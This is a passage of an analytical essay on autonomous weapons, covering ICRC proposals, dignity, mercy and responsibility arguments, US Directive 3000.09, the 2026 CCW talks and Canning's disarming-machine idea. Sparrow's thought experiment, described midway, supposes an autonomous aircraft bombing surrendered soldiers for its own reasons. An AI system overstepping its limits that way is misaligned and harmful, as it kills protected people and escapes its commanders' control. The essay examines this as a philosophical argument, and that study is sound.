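| Limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships | A drone that hunts pickup trucks because enemy fighters use some of them |
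| Limit the area and duration of the operation | A drone that searches a whole province for a week |
| Limit the number of attacks | A swarm that keeps attacking for as long as it finds matches |
| Allow use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | An anti-radar drone over a city |
| As far as feasible, let a human supervise, intervene and switch the weapon off; otherwise, make it destroy or disable itself | A mine that nobody can switch off and that stays live after the war |

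These rules are a contextual form of control for objects but come close to the strict form for people, because a human would have to select each person whom a weapon attacks. The ICRC stressed in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper for the treaty conference of November 2026, that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

The ICRC gives legal and ethical reasons for treating people differently from objects as targets. A person can surrender at any moment and stop being a lawful target, while a warship generally remains one. Existing weapons rules make a similar distinction. The mine ban left out anti-vehicle mines, and the rules on exploding bullets and blinding lasers protect people but allow explosive shells and lasers to be used against equipment.

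Those precedents give less reason to think a ban would work. The ICRC itself attributes the success of the rules on exploding bullets and blinding lasers partly to the timing, since no army had yet fielded those weapons. Autonomous weapons are already in use, so mines are the closer comparison, and some military powers have refused to give up mines before their rivals do.

The ICRC also replies to the argument from speed in its position paper. If an autonomous weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the ICRC thinks the duty to take precautions may require using a slower weapon that would let a human prevent civilian harm. Trabucco and Heller use the same duty to argue that armies may have to use autonomous weapons. Both can be right, because the duty favours whichever available weapon would harm fewer civilians, and the harm depends on the weapon and where it is used.

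### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, thought that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it is more accurate than a human. His argument, as Heller quotes it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone is acceptable only if the killer treats them as a human being.
2. This requires a human to "decide afresh" each time whether to use force.
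3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person, no human makes that decision about that person.
4. The weapon therefore treats the person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting", which is wrong whatever the results.

Heller answers that humans do decide, because they choose the kinds of people and objects the machine will attack. He adds that many accepted weapons and tactics fail the same test. The crew of a B-52 bomber at 25,000 feet does not consider the people below individually. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, attacks any submarine it finds in range. Soldiers using barrage fire fill an area with bullets or shells without aiming at anyone in particular. Heller also doubts that victims care whether a human or a machine sent the missile, since they usually cannot tell. He thinks many would prefer a quick death from an accurate machine to a slow one from a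 bayonet.

These examples are a serious problem for the second premise, at least for anyone who accepts the older methods. But they differ from one another. A gunner who fires at a hillside has judged that the enemy is there now, while a commander who sends a drone to search a district for a day has made no such judgment about most of the places where it might attack. The difference is one of degree, so it supports limits on area and duration better than a rule that a human must approve every attack.

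The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, builds a different argument from dignity. He begins with Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we do to another person, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". It may look as if nobody stands in this relationship to the victim of an autonomous weapon. Sparrow concedes, however, that the weapon may simply be a tool, in which case the relationship is between the victim and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a map coordinate does not know her victims either. So he falls back on social convention:

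1. Even in war, people must respect the humanity of their enemies.
2. Shared social understandings partly determine what counts as respect.
3. Most people regard sending a robot to kill someone as deeply disrespectful.
4. Doing so is therefore wrong, however reliable the robot is.

Sparrow compares this to mutilating a corpse, which causes the dead person no pain but is still a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Heller's comparison with bombers is weaker here, because a convention can condemn one practice and tolerate a similar one. The third premise is the weak point. Sparrow relies on a survey that found strong hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, but people may be hostile because they expect the robots to malfunction. Conventions can also change as people get used to a weapon. And banning a weapon that spared civilians would lead to more civilian deaths, which a ban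 on mutilating corpses does not. Sparrow admits that his case is "much weaker than critics might prefer", though he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

Neither version fits the ICRC's distinction between targeting people and targeting objects very well. If a drone selects a tank and burns the four people inside, no human has considered them individually, yet the ICRC would restrict such a weapon, not ban it. A supporter of the distinction could reply that the attack is aimed at the tank, but that makes little difference to what happens to the crew.

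Some writers add that killing is honourable only if the killer risks his own life. As Heller points out, this would also make killing by snipers, bombers and remotely piloted drones dishonourable. It is an objection to taking soldiers out of danger, and it applies whether a human or a machine selects the target.

### The argument from mercy

At Anzio in the Second World War, some British soldiers saw a German soldier who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed. They could lawfully have shot him. Instead they scared him away. Michael Walzer used this story, which Heller retells, as an example of compassion in war. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus draws a conclusion about machines from cases like it:

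1. A soldier may spare an enemy whom the law permits him to kill.
2. It is valuable to preserve this freedom, even if soldiers seldom use it.
3. An autonomous weapon cannot spare anyone out of pity.
4. A human should therefore make the decision at the point where force is used.

Asaro goes further and claims that the law requires soldiers to apply compassion. Heller is right to reject this. The law protects an enemy who is out of the fight, but otherwise soldiers may attack him at any time, even when he is asleep.

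Heller also thinks the moral argument exaggerates how often mercy matters. Most killing now happens at a distance, and figures from Vietnam suggest that about 90% of soldiers fired at the enemy in combat. Compassion cannot prevent mistakes, and by one estimate he cites, misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Mercy may also endanger others. The sergeant at Anzio complained that the German would tell his friends where the British trenches were, and the German may have gone on to kill someone.

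The Vietnam figure proves little, because it does not show why the other 10% held their fire. Distance does not always rule out mercy. A drone operator may watch one man's face and movements on camera for several minutes, which a rifleman at 300 metres could not do. Heller's argument about the harm mercy can do is better, but it assumes that killing the German would have done more good than sparing him, which nobody at Anzio could have known.

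Mercy may matter most when a soldier refuses an order to kill civilians. Heller replies that engineers could program a machine never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, and that soldiers seem to obey criminal orders more often than they refuse them. But refusals may be harder to count than massacres because they may leave no record. And a government planning a massacre would leave out the restriction on attacking civilians, and could then carry out its plan with the cooperation of far fewer people.

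The argument from mercy does not apply to attacks on missiles or empty vehicles, since there is nobody there to spare. For attacks on people, it supports the strict form of control, because only someone who can see the person and still stop the attack can show mercy. It therefore fits the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people better than the argument from dignity does, though it is a modest argument if soldiers rarely use their freedom to show mercy.

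### The argument from responsibility

In an earlier article, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misread the scene. It has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow argues that here there is nobody to charge:

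1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer is not responsible if she warned buyers about the risk, or if the machine learned from experience and chose something she could not predict.
3. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose the target, because he did not control the choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
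5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimum of respect for the enemy and their families. He also considers it a practical necessity, because the laws of war would lose much of their effect if there were no one to prosecute. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough that his commander does not fully control him but understands too little to deserve punishment.

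Other philosophers have tried to close the gap by finding someone to hold responsible. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Consent makes it less unfair to blame that person, but it would not help prosecutors much, because a general who volunteers for blame still did not intend the crime.

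Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than the title of his paper suggests. He accepted in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were like artillery, for which the officer who fires is responsible. In his later article, he wrote that the argument depends on a demanding idea of autonomy, and that some weapons then in development would have no agency at all. A drone that matches vehicles against a stored profile does not choose anything in his sense, so if it kills the wrong people, responsibility depends on what its users knew.

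### Who would be guilty of one mistaken strike

Suppose a captain launches a drone that searches two square kilometres for armoured vehicles. It destroys an ambulance and kills three medics. The captain reports to a colonel, and an engineer at a private company tested the recognition software.

Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors generally have to prove intent and knowledge. Knowing that a crime was virtually certain to follow is enough. Awareness of a mere risk, which lawyers call recklessness, sometimes suffices under customary international law, but not at the court. The exception is command responsibility, under which a military commander is guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing or about to commit crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The table applies these rules, as Heller explains them,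 to four versions of the strike.

| What people knew before the launch | Captain | Engineer | Colonel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody suspected that the drone could make this mistake | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty, because no subordinate committed a crime |
| The captain knew that the drone was virtually certain to hit the ambulance | Guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if he knew or should have known, and did not act |
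| The captain knew only that there was a risk | Probably not guilty at the court, possibly guilty under customary law | Not guilty | Depends on whether the captain committed a crime |
| The engineer knew that the software confused ambulances with armoured vehicles, and hid it | Not guilty | Disputed | Not guilty |

Heller discusses a similar case, in which a weapon mistakes police for soldiers, and concludes that the programmer could be guilty of aiding and abetting. That seems doubtful at the International Criminal Court, because the engineer knew of a flaw but did not know that a crime was virtually certain. It would also be hard to convict the engineer of aiding a crime that the captain did not commit.

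He is more convincing about cases where many people worked on a weapon and nobody can tell who was at fault. In the case of Naser Orić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not name the person who committed the crime to convict a commander, but only show that the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control. A company executive can be similarly liable for employees' crimes, although prosecutors must prove that he knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

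Heller accepts that there is a real gap if nobody suspected the flaw, but he points out that the same gap exists without autonomous weapons. A soldier who fires a missile at an ambulance because he honestly believes it is a tank has not committed a war crime, even if he was grossly careless, and neither has his commander. Heller concludes that the important question is whether machines would make such mistakes more often than soldiers.

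This seems right for a single strike but is less convincing for a weapon that an army uses hundreds of times. Suppose that after the ambulance, tests show that the drone attacks a protected vehicle in one launch out of fifty, and the colonel keeps using it. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one more such attack in 200 launches is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Yet the chance for each launch is only 2%, far from virtual certainty. Heller says that an operator could hardly plead ignorance after earlier failures, but at the International Criminal Court the colonel could admit that he knew the risk and argue that he never knew any particular attack would be a crime. A soldier who repeatedly shot at ambulances by mistake would be less of a problem, because his superiors could take away his weapon without finding fault with every other soldier who carried the same one.

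Heller's comparison also fails for the aircraft that Sparrow imagined. A human who deliberately bombed surrendering soldiers would be guilty of a war crime, but if the aircraft did it, perhaps nobody would be. This matters more if armies field weapons that work out their own means to an end in ways their users cannot foresee. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would cover these without requiring a human to approve every shot from other autonomous weapons.

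## The case for human responsibility without a fixed level of control

The United States accepts that humans must answer for what their weapons do, but it opposes any international rule setting a fixed level of human control over attacks. Its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", under which a person might approve every shot in one mission and none in another. The dispute is about removing people from the decision to attack; the American position does not limit removing soldiers from danger. It also allows weapons that select people as targets, although these normally need approval from senior officials.

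### The American argument

Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani set out the American case in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law of armed conflict already requires human judgment where it matters most, in distinction, proportionality and precautions.
2. How much a human must do at the moment of attack depends on the weapon, the mission and the surroundings, so no single threshold suits every case.
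3. A fixed threshold would handicap armies that obey it against enemies that don't.
4. People remain accountable throughout. Commanders set the limits of the mission, operators monitor the weapon and step in when necessary, and lawyers review it before anyone uses it.
5. States should therefore put existing law into practice instead of writing new standards.

The right amount of human control almost certainly varies with the situation. A system that shoots down drones over a base under heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition such as the Harpy over a crowded city. Many states that want a treaty agree. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the draft before the expert group in Geneva in December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which also lets the human role vary. The argument against a single threshold therefore works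 against a rule that someone must approve each attack, but not against this wording. The remaining dispute is over who decides what is appropriate. Pentagon officials decide under American policy, whereas a treaty would at least give other governments an agreed text with which to challenge them.

The claim that existing law is enough is weaker, because appealing to it doesn't settle some disagreements about what it requires. The ICRC and Sari, for example, disagree about whether the same legal duties allow a machine to do part of the checking after launch. The United States would work out such details gradually. Its delegate suggested in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, that states voluntarily tell one another how they carry out their legal duties, and that subgroups study the legal and technical questions over several years.

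The worry that enemies will ignore the rules applies to every limit on weapons, including the ban on poison gas. How much it matters depends on what an army would give up by following the rules. A crew might lose its ship if it had to approve each shot at incoming missiles, but it might only lose some targets if it had to look at a street before attacking.

Accountability is also harder to preserve than the argument suggests. When a weapon makes a mistake that no one foresaw, criminal law may not hold anyone responsible. In those cases, accountability has to mean an inquiry, a dismissal or compensation. These do not require proof of criminal intent, but they usually depend on a government's willingness to investigate itself.

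In March 2026, when over 70 states supported a binding standard of human control, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Mako and Al-Thani report that the delegation preferred this phrase because it better matched the flexible standard in American policy while still meeting legal requirements. They also report an American concern that too much emphasis on technical control over machines can obscure the accountability of commanders and operators.

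The choice of words has practical consequences. "Control" is a relationship between a person and a weapon, and a commander may lose it when her drone loses its radio link. She can still exercise "judgement and care" before launch, because these describe her own behaviour. "Good faith" would protect a commander who decided honestly on the information she had, even if the result was terrible. It is a sensible test of a person's guilt but a poor test of a weapon, because an honest and careful officer can still rely on a weapon that performs badly.

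### Directive 3000.09

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and replaced with a new version on 25 January 2023.

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force |
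| Care | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |
| Testing | The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it |
| Limits of the attack | The weapon must finish within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator |
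| Changes | If the weapon's way of operating changes, for example through machine learning, testers must examine it again |
| Training and controls | Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and their training must cover the weapon's limits |
| Shutdown | The department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways |

Weapons that select their own targets generally also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs approval again before it goes into service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can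 waive this review for urgent military need.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from the rest of the directive:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that a human has selected. If one is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle and loses its link, it must not select new targets.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles.
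- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by striking objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar.

All the exemptions for autonomous weapons are limited to attacks on objects. American policy, like the Red Cross's proposed rules, thus treats people differently from objects as targets, but it requires an extra review for autonomous weapons that target people, while the Red Cross would ban them. Only the exemption for non-lethal force lets an autonomous weapon work without a human supervisor, and it is narrow. Such a weapon may jam a truck's radio without senior approval, but it would normally need that approval to shoot out the truck's engine, because doing so is kinetic force.

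The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It would therefore not cover the CAPTOR mine, which lay unattended until it detected a submarine.

None of these provisions requires a human in the loop. The senior review exists to approve weapons that attack without further human action, so the directive does not ban them. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the policy is meant to let the department field autonomous weapons safely and lawfully if it needs them. "Human judgment" in the directive means deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can do all of that before launch. Mako and Al-Thani write that operators must keep the ability to override the weapon, but even on that reading the human supervises the weapon ("on the loop") rather than approving each attack ("in the loop").

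A small difference in how a weapon is used can determine whether it needs the senior review. A homing missile that looks for its target only after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely to find only the target they chose. The same missile might have to choose among several objects if it were fired into a busier area.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline passed in early September. Tan (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that the government had not published a new version by late September. It is hard to predict from the memorandum whether the update will loosen the rules. Trump complains in it that "undue bureaucracy" slowed the adoption of AI, but he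 also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies that sell AI to the armed forces can try to add their own limits by contract. Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to Mako and Al-Thani, the Pentagon resisted and insisted on access for "any lawful use". OpenAI then reached an agreement that refers to existing policy requirements for human control.

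A contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons would hold whatever the Pentagon's own policy was, while a reference to existing requirements restricts the Pentagon only where those requirements do. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, so OpenAI's terms, as Mako and Al-Thani describe them, would seem to allow its models in an autonomous weapon that had passed the senior review. If the Pentagon loosened the directive, the restriction might loosen too, unless the contract specifies a version of the directive.

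The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's side. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, materially change, or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Waivers can last up to a year. Trump names no company, but the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the order to end contracts is largely considered a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic.

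The government has a good reason not to depend on a supplier that could switch off a model in the middle of a battle. That is a weaker reason to reject a limit agreed before the sale, since commanders would know about it and could buy something else for the missions it excludes. The memorandum does not clearly distinguish between a supplier switching off a model and a limit agreed in advance. Its general policy, in force since June, favours the kind of terms OpenAI accepted over the kind Anthropic wanted.

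### Russia, China and the states seeking a treaty

Russia accepts the term "human control", which the United States refused in March, but this commits Russia to very little because it would let each state choose the form of control. Its delegate also argued in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have big advantages for complying with humanitarian law. The United States avoids the word "control" but has published, in some detail, what its own weapons must be able to do.

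China's position is less clear. Its delegate welcomed the expert group's work in September and supported the continued development of rules under the CCW, but did not specify whether they should be binding. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five features of them: they are lethal, act without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. Few commanders want a weapon they cannot stop, so if the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover almost nothing an army would want.

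Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama lead the states that want a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigning groups, counted over 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that by the middle of the November conference the coalition counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That count can include states with widely different levels of enthusiasm.

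Several American allies oppose binding rules or take a position in between. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two European Union diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted such rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. India asked in September for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology.

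### The expert text of September 2026

These governments did agree on one text, the nonbinding report that the expert group adopted on 4 September 2026. It requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks with autonomous weapons comply with the law. According to the chair, it also specifies how people exercise this control and judgment, requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, and lists measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability.

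The word order of "control and human judgment" was a compromise. It attaches "human" only to "judgment", which could suggest that a machine might exercise the control. In another United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new phrase because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. They need not do so at the moment of attack. Italy's delegate understood the control as direct or indirect. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the phrase sets no new legal standard, does not require constant direct control, and allows autonomous functions within limits that a human has authorised. If Turkey is right, a commander who sets sensible limits and launches the weapon has done most of what the text requires.

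An earlier version of the document required more. According to Prokerala's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it behind closed doors on the final day. They removed a provision on ethical considerations and requirements that autonomous weapons operate predictably and reliably and that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

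The last of these came closest to requiring a human in the loop, and the American objection to it is easy to understand in the case of missile defence. Opposition to predictability and reliability is much harder to understand, because the United States' own directive requires weapons to work as expected. Tan, also citing the Post, notes that several of the deleted provisions resemble parts of that directive. Perhaps the Americans did not want to turn a policy they can change into an international commitment that others could hold them to. Or they may have been making room for the revised directive. The State Department did not respond to the Post's request for comment.

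Human Rights Watch (2026) described the final report as "significantly watered down", but the American delegate praised its paragraphs on control and human judgment as critical advances. France's delegate was also broadly pleased, but listed what was still missing: legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, technical details of testing, and ways to put accountability into practice.

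### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The expert group had worked since 2023 under a mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without deciding what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). States that wanted a treaty hoped the CCW's review conference in November 2026 would replace this with a mandate to negotiate one. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) followed the changes in the proposed wording.

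| Time | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority supports it, and a dozen states support a one-year deadline |
| Thursday evening | The main parts are in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" is an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
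| Friday night | First a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably become a protocol, then one with binding and non-binding "elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions are gone |

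Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Stanciuc reports that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Under the final decision, the expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

The change of verb in the November decision matters less than the fact that the decision does not specify the instrument's legal form. In 2019 the UN General Assembly voted, on a Russian proposal, to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted one five years later, but that mandate named a convention from the start. Under the November decision, any of the CCW's 128 parties can refuse a binding protocol at the end. Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". It goes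 beyond the old mandate in one respect, because the group now has to draft a whole instrument instead of a set of elements.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as most states did for land mines in 1997. Negotiating elsewhere would free them from the American and Russian vetoes, but a treaty that neither country joined would not bind two of the armies that matter most. For a similar reason, South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the talks.

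### How a flexible standard can become a formality

Mako and Al-Thani think the American standard may work in short, narrow engagements, where an operator can concentrate and decide deliberately. They are much less confident about a long war with thousands of targets. They point to Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target that software had recommended. An army could call those twenty seconds an appropriate level of judgment, because nothing in the phrase rules that out. They warn that, without stronger safeguards, the standard could become "more formal than substantive".

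The American reply is that planning before the mission, rules of engagement and reviews after incidents all limit what a commander can treat as appropriate, as do the testing and training in the directive. Mako and Al-Thani also acknowledge that the Israeli systems and rules differ markedly from American doctrine.

Another serious reply to the critics is that a rule requiring only a human in the loop would not have prevented the problem in the Gaza example, because a human did approve each target. A required signature can become a formality just as easily as a requirement for appropriate judgment. The person who signed lacked a minimum amount of time and information.

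Mako and Al-Thani propose minimum review procedures, systems that operators can understand better, and stricter control for riskier functions. An army might, for instance, let a gun shoot down missiles without human approval but require two people to check independent evidence before an attack on a person in a city. Setting different minimum levels of control for different kinds of attack would answer the American objection to a single level. The United States could adopt these minimums in its own directive without waiting for a treaty. Its refusal to accept fixed minimums even for the riskiest attacks is the weakest part of its position.

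Outsiders also have little way to tell how strict the present system is. When DefenseScoop asked about the senior review, the Pentagon declined to comment on any particular weapon. Congress knows more because it has required the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days, disclose waivers, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. But these laws mostly require disclosure, and the department can still rewrite the directive itself, whereas a statute would be harder to change. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

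## The proposal that machines disarm people instead of killing them

The American directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review only for attacks on objects. John Canning, at a US Navy weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, made a similar distinction six years before the directive's first version. He wanted machines to attack weapons without a human decision and to target people as little as possible.

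### A rule that came from lawyers

According to NAVSEA, the Navy command above the laboratory, Canning began working on the autonomous use of weapons in late 2002. On 23 September 2003, the laboratory brought its engineers together with lawyers from the Navy and the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Canning (2009) recounts in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* that the engineers wanted to know what it would take to build armed machines that could decide for themselves when to fire, and that they expected the law to be a major problem.

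*Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems* (Canning and Dabringer, 2010) describes the position that came out of Canning's talks with the Navy's lawyers. A machine designed to target people would need a human in the loop to identify targets and control the weapon. A machine designed to target the "bow" or the "arrow", but not the "archer", might be allowed to fire on its own. The bow is whatever a person fights with, such as a rifle, a tank or a warship, and the arrow is whatever it fires.

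Canning proposed this partly to avoid the cost of tying one operator to each armed machine. If the machines could attack weapons unaided, one operator could look after many of them. He also gave a humanitarian reason in his 2006 briefing, arguing that needless destruction can prolong a war and make a lasting peace harder to secure.

Under his plan, the same machine would have an autonomous mode for attacking weapons and a remote-controlled mode for attacking people, for example to disable the enemy's command structure. An operator would switch between the modes with a "Dial-a-Level" control.

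The switch is convenient but risky. A commander who expects jamming has a reason to leave the machine in autonomous mode, and outsiders would have trouble telling which mode it was in, as with the South Korean sentry gun.

### The table of targets

Canning set out his rule in a pair of two-by-two tables. The first shows what anyone may legally attack, depending on whether the people and the things present are military objectives. The second shows the smaller set of targets he would let an autonomous machine attack. The table below combines them, with invented examples.

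| What is there | What the law lets a soldier target | What the machine may target by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Both the person and the thing are military objectives (a soldier with a rifle) | Both | The thing only |
| Only the thing is a military objective (a radar with civilians nearby) | The thing | The thing |
| Only the person is a military objective (an unarmed officer in a civilian car) | The person | Nothing |
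| Neither is a military objective (a family at home) | Nothing | Nothing |

The restriction changes the first and third rows, which both concern enemy fighters, but not the second, where civilians are in danger. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) points out in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that the Harpy drone cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. Canning's table leaves out proportionality, so someone would have to make that judgment separately. His rule therefore does more to protect enemy soldiers from machines than to protect civilians.

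Canning listed weapons already in service, including the Phalanx gun, the Patriot and the CAPTOR mine, to show that his idea had legal precedent. He also listed a version of the Tomahawk missile that the Navy had from 1983 to about 1992. The crew fired it towards a ship beyond the horizon, and it flew a winding path near the ship's expected position while searching for it by radar. These weapons are good precedents for attacking ships, missiles and radars, which have distinctive signatures, but poor ones for attacking a rifle, because none of them picks out an object in a person's hands.

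Canning also relied on the contrast between anti-personnel and anti-tank mines. In 2006, he attributed this contrast to anti-personnel mines staying lethal for decades. In 2010, he and Dabringer wrote instead that such mines cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. The later explanation fits his plan better, since anti-tank mines can also outlast a war, but his own machine would then have to make that distinction.

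### An encounter with an armed soldier

Suppose one of Canning's machines meets a soldier on foot. The functions listed in his briefing would fit together like this:

1. The machine searches for weapons with several sensors, such as imaging radar and infrared cameras.
2. Its software identifies an object as a weapon. It can send details of an unfamiliar weapon to other machines.
3. Through a powerful loudspeaker, it warns the soldier that it is targeting his weapon and gives him a chance to abandon it.
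4. If he keeps it, the machine uses a non-lethal device, such as the Active Denial heat beam, to drive him away from it.
5. It destroys the weapon with a gun, a missile or directed energy.
6. It keeps its sensor data, so that the army can check afterwards whether the enemy tricked it.

Canning acknowledged that an enemy could abandon his weapon and live, or keep using it and die. He also expected the machines to draw fire, and he listed "kill the source" among their defences because whoever was shooting had already shown hostile intent. If the source is a man with a rifle, it is hard to see how the machine would destroy the rifle without killing him.

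Canning liked to describe a "dream machine" that would disarm enemy soldiers instead of killing them. It would walk up to a soldier, take his rifle, saw it in half with a diamond-tipped saw, give him the two halves and tell him to have a nice day.

Weapons that people ride in are an easier case. Canning and Dabringer explain that a machine could disable a ship's engine or steering, which is called a mobility kill, instead of sinking the ship and drowning its crew. It could also put a hole through a tank's gun barrel so that the tank can't do its job, which is called a mission kill. They accept that some crew members may die anyway, because the crew are lawful targets.

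### When soldiers are already in a machine's power

Canning presented disarming people as better policy than killing them. Two philosophers have argued that the law sometimes requires an attacker to spare soldiers who are armed, healthy and have not surrendered. Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, start from Article 41 of Additional Protocol I. It protects people who have surrendered or are incapacitated, but also anyone "in the power of an adverse Party", provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The argument runs as follows:

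1. Soldiers are in the enemy's power if they can neither harm the enemy nor otherwise affect the fighting.
2. Soldiers with rifles can often do nothing to a heavily armoured machine or a high-flying drone.
3. If there is nobody else whom they could harm, they are in the power of the side that owns the machine.
4. The machine may therefore not attack them, even though they still hold their rifles.

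Umbrello and Wood illustrate this with tanks. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Coalition tank brigade far from any other troops or civilians meets an Iraqi platoon with rifles and no radio. The rifles can't harm the tanks, so the crews should treat the Iraqis as out of the fight. If Coalition soldiers are walking beside the tanks, the same Iraqis are lawful targets. They are no better able to defend themselves, but they are no longer powerless because they could shoot those soldiers. Similarly, an autonomous Reaper drone flying alone should spare a company of fighters isolated in the hills, but might attack them if it were protecting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground.

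This is doubtful as an account of existing law. Air forces regularly bomb soldiers who cannot shoot back, and the law generally allows it. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct answer to the example of a supply train far from the front, which an air force may lawfully bomb even though the soldiers on board are not yet fighting. They also accept that people can reasonably disagree about their own tank example.

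The argument works better as a moral one, though it applies to few cases today. A soldier who cannot harm a drone may still ambush a patrol a few hours later. The argument would apply to more enemy soldiers as an army replaced its own soldiers with machines, because the enemy would have fewer people to harm. An army with no soldiers in danger might lose much of its justification for killing enemy soldiers.

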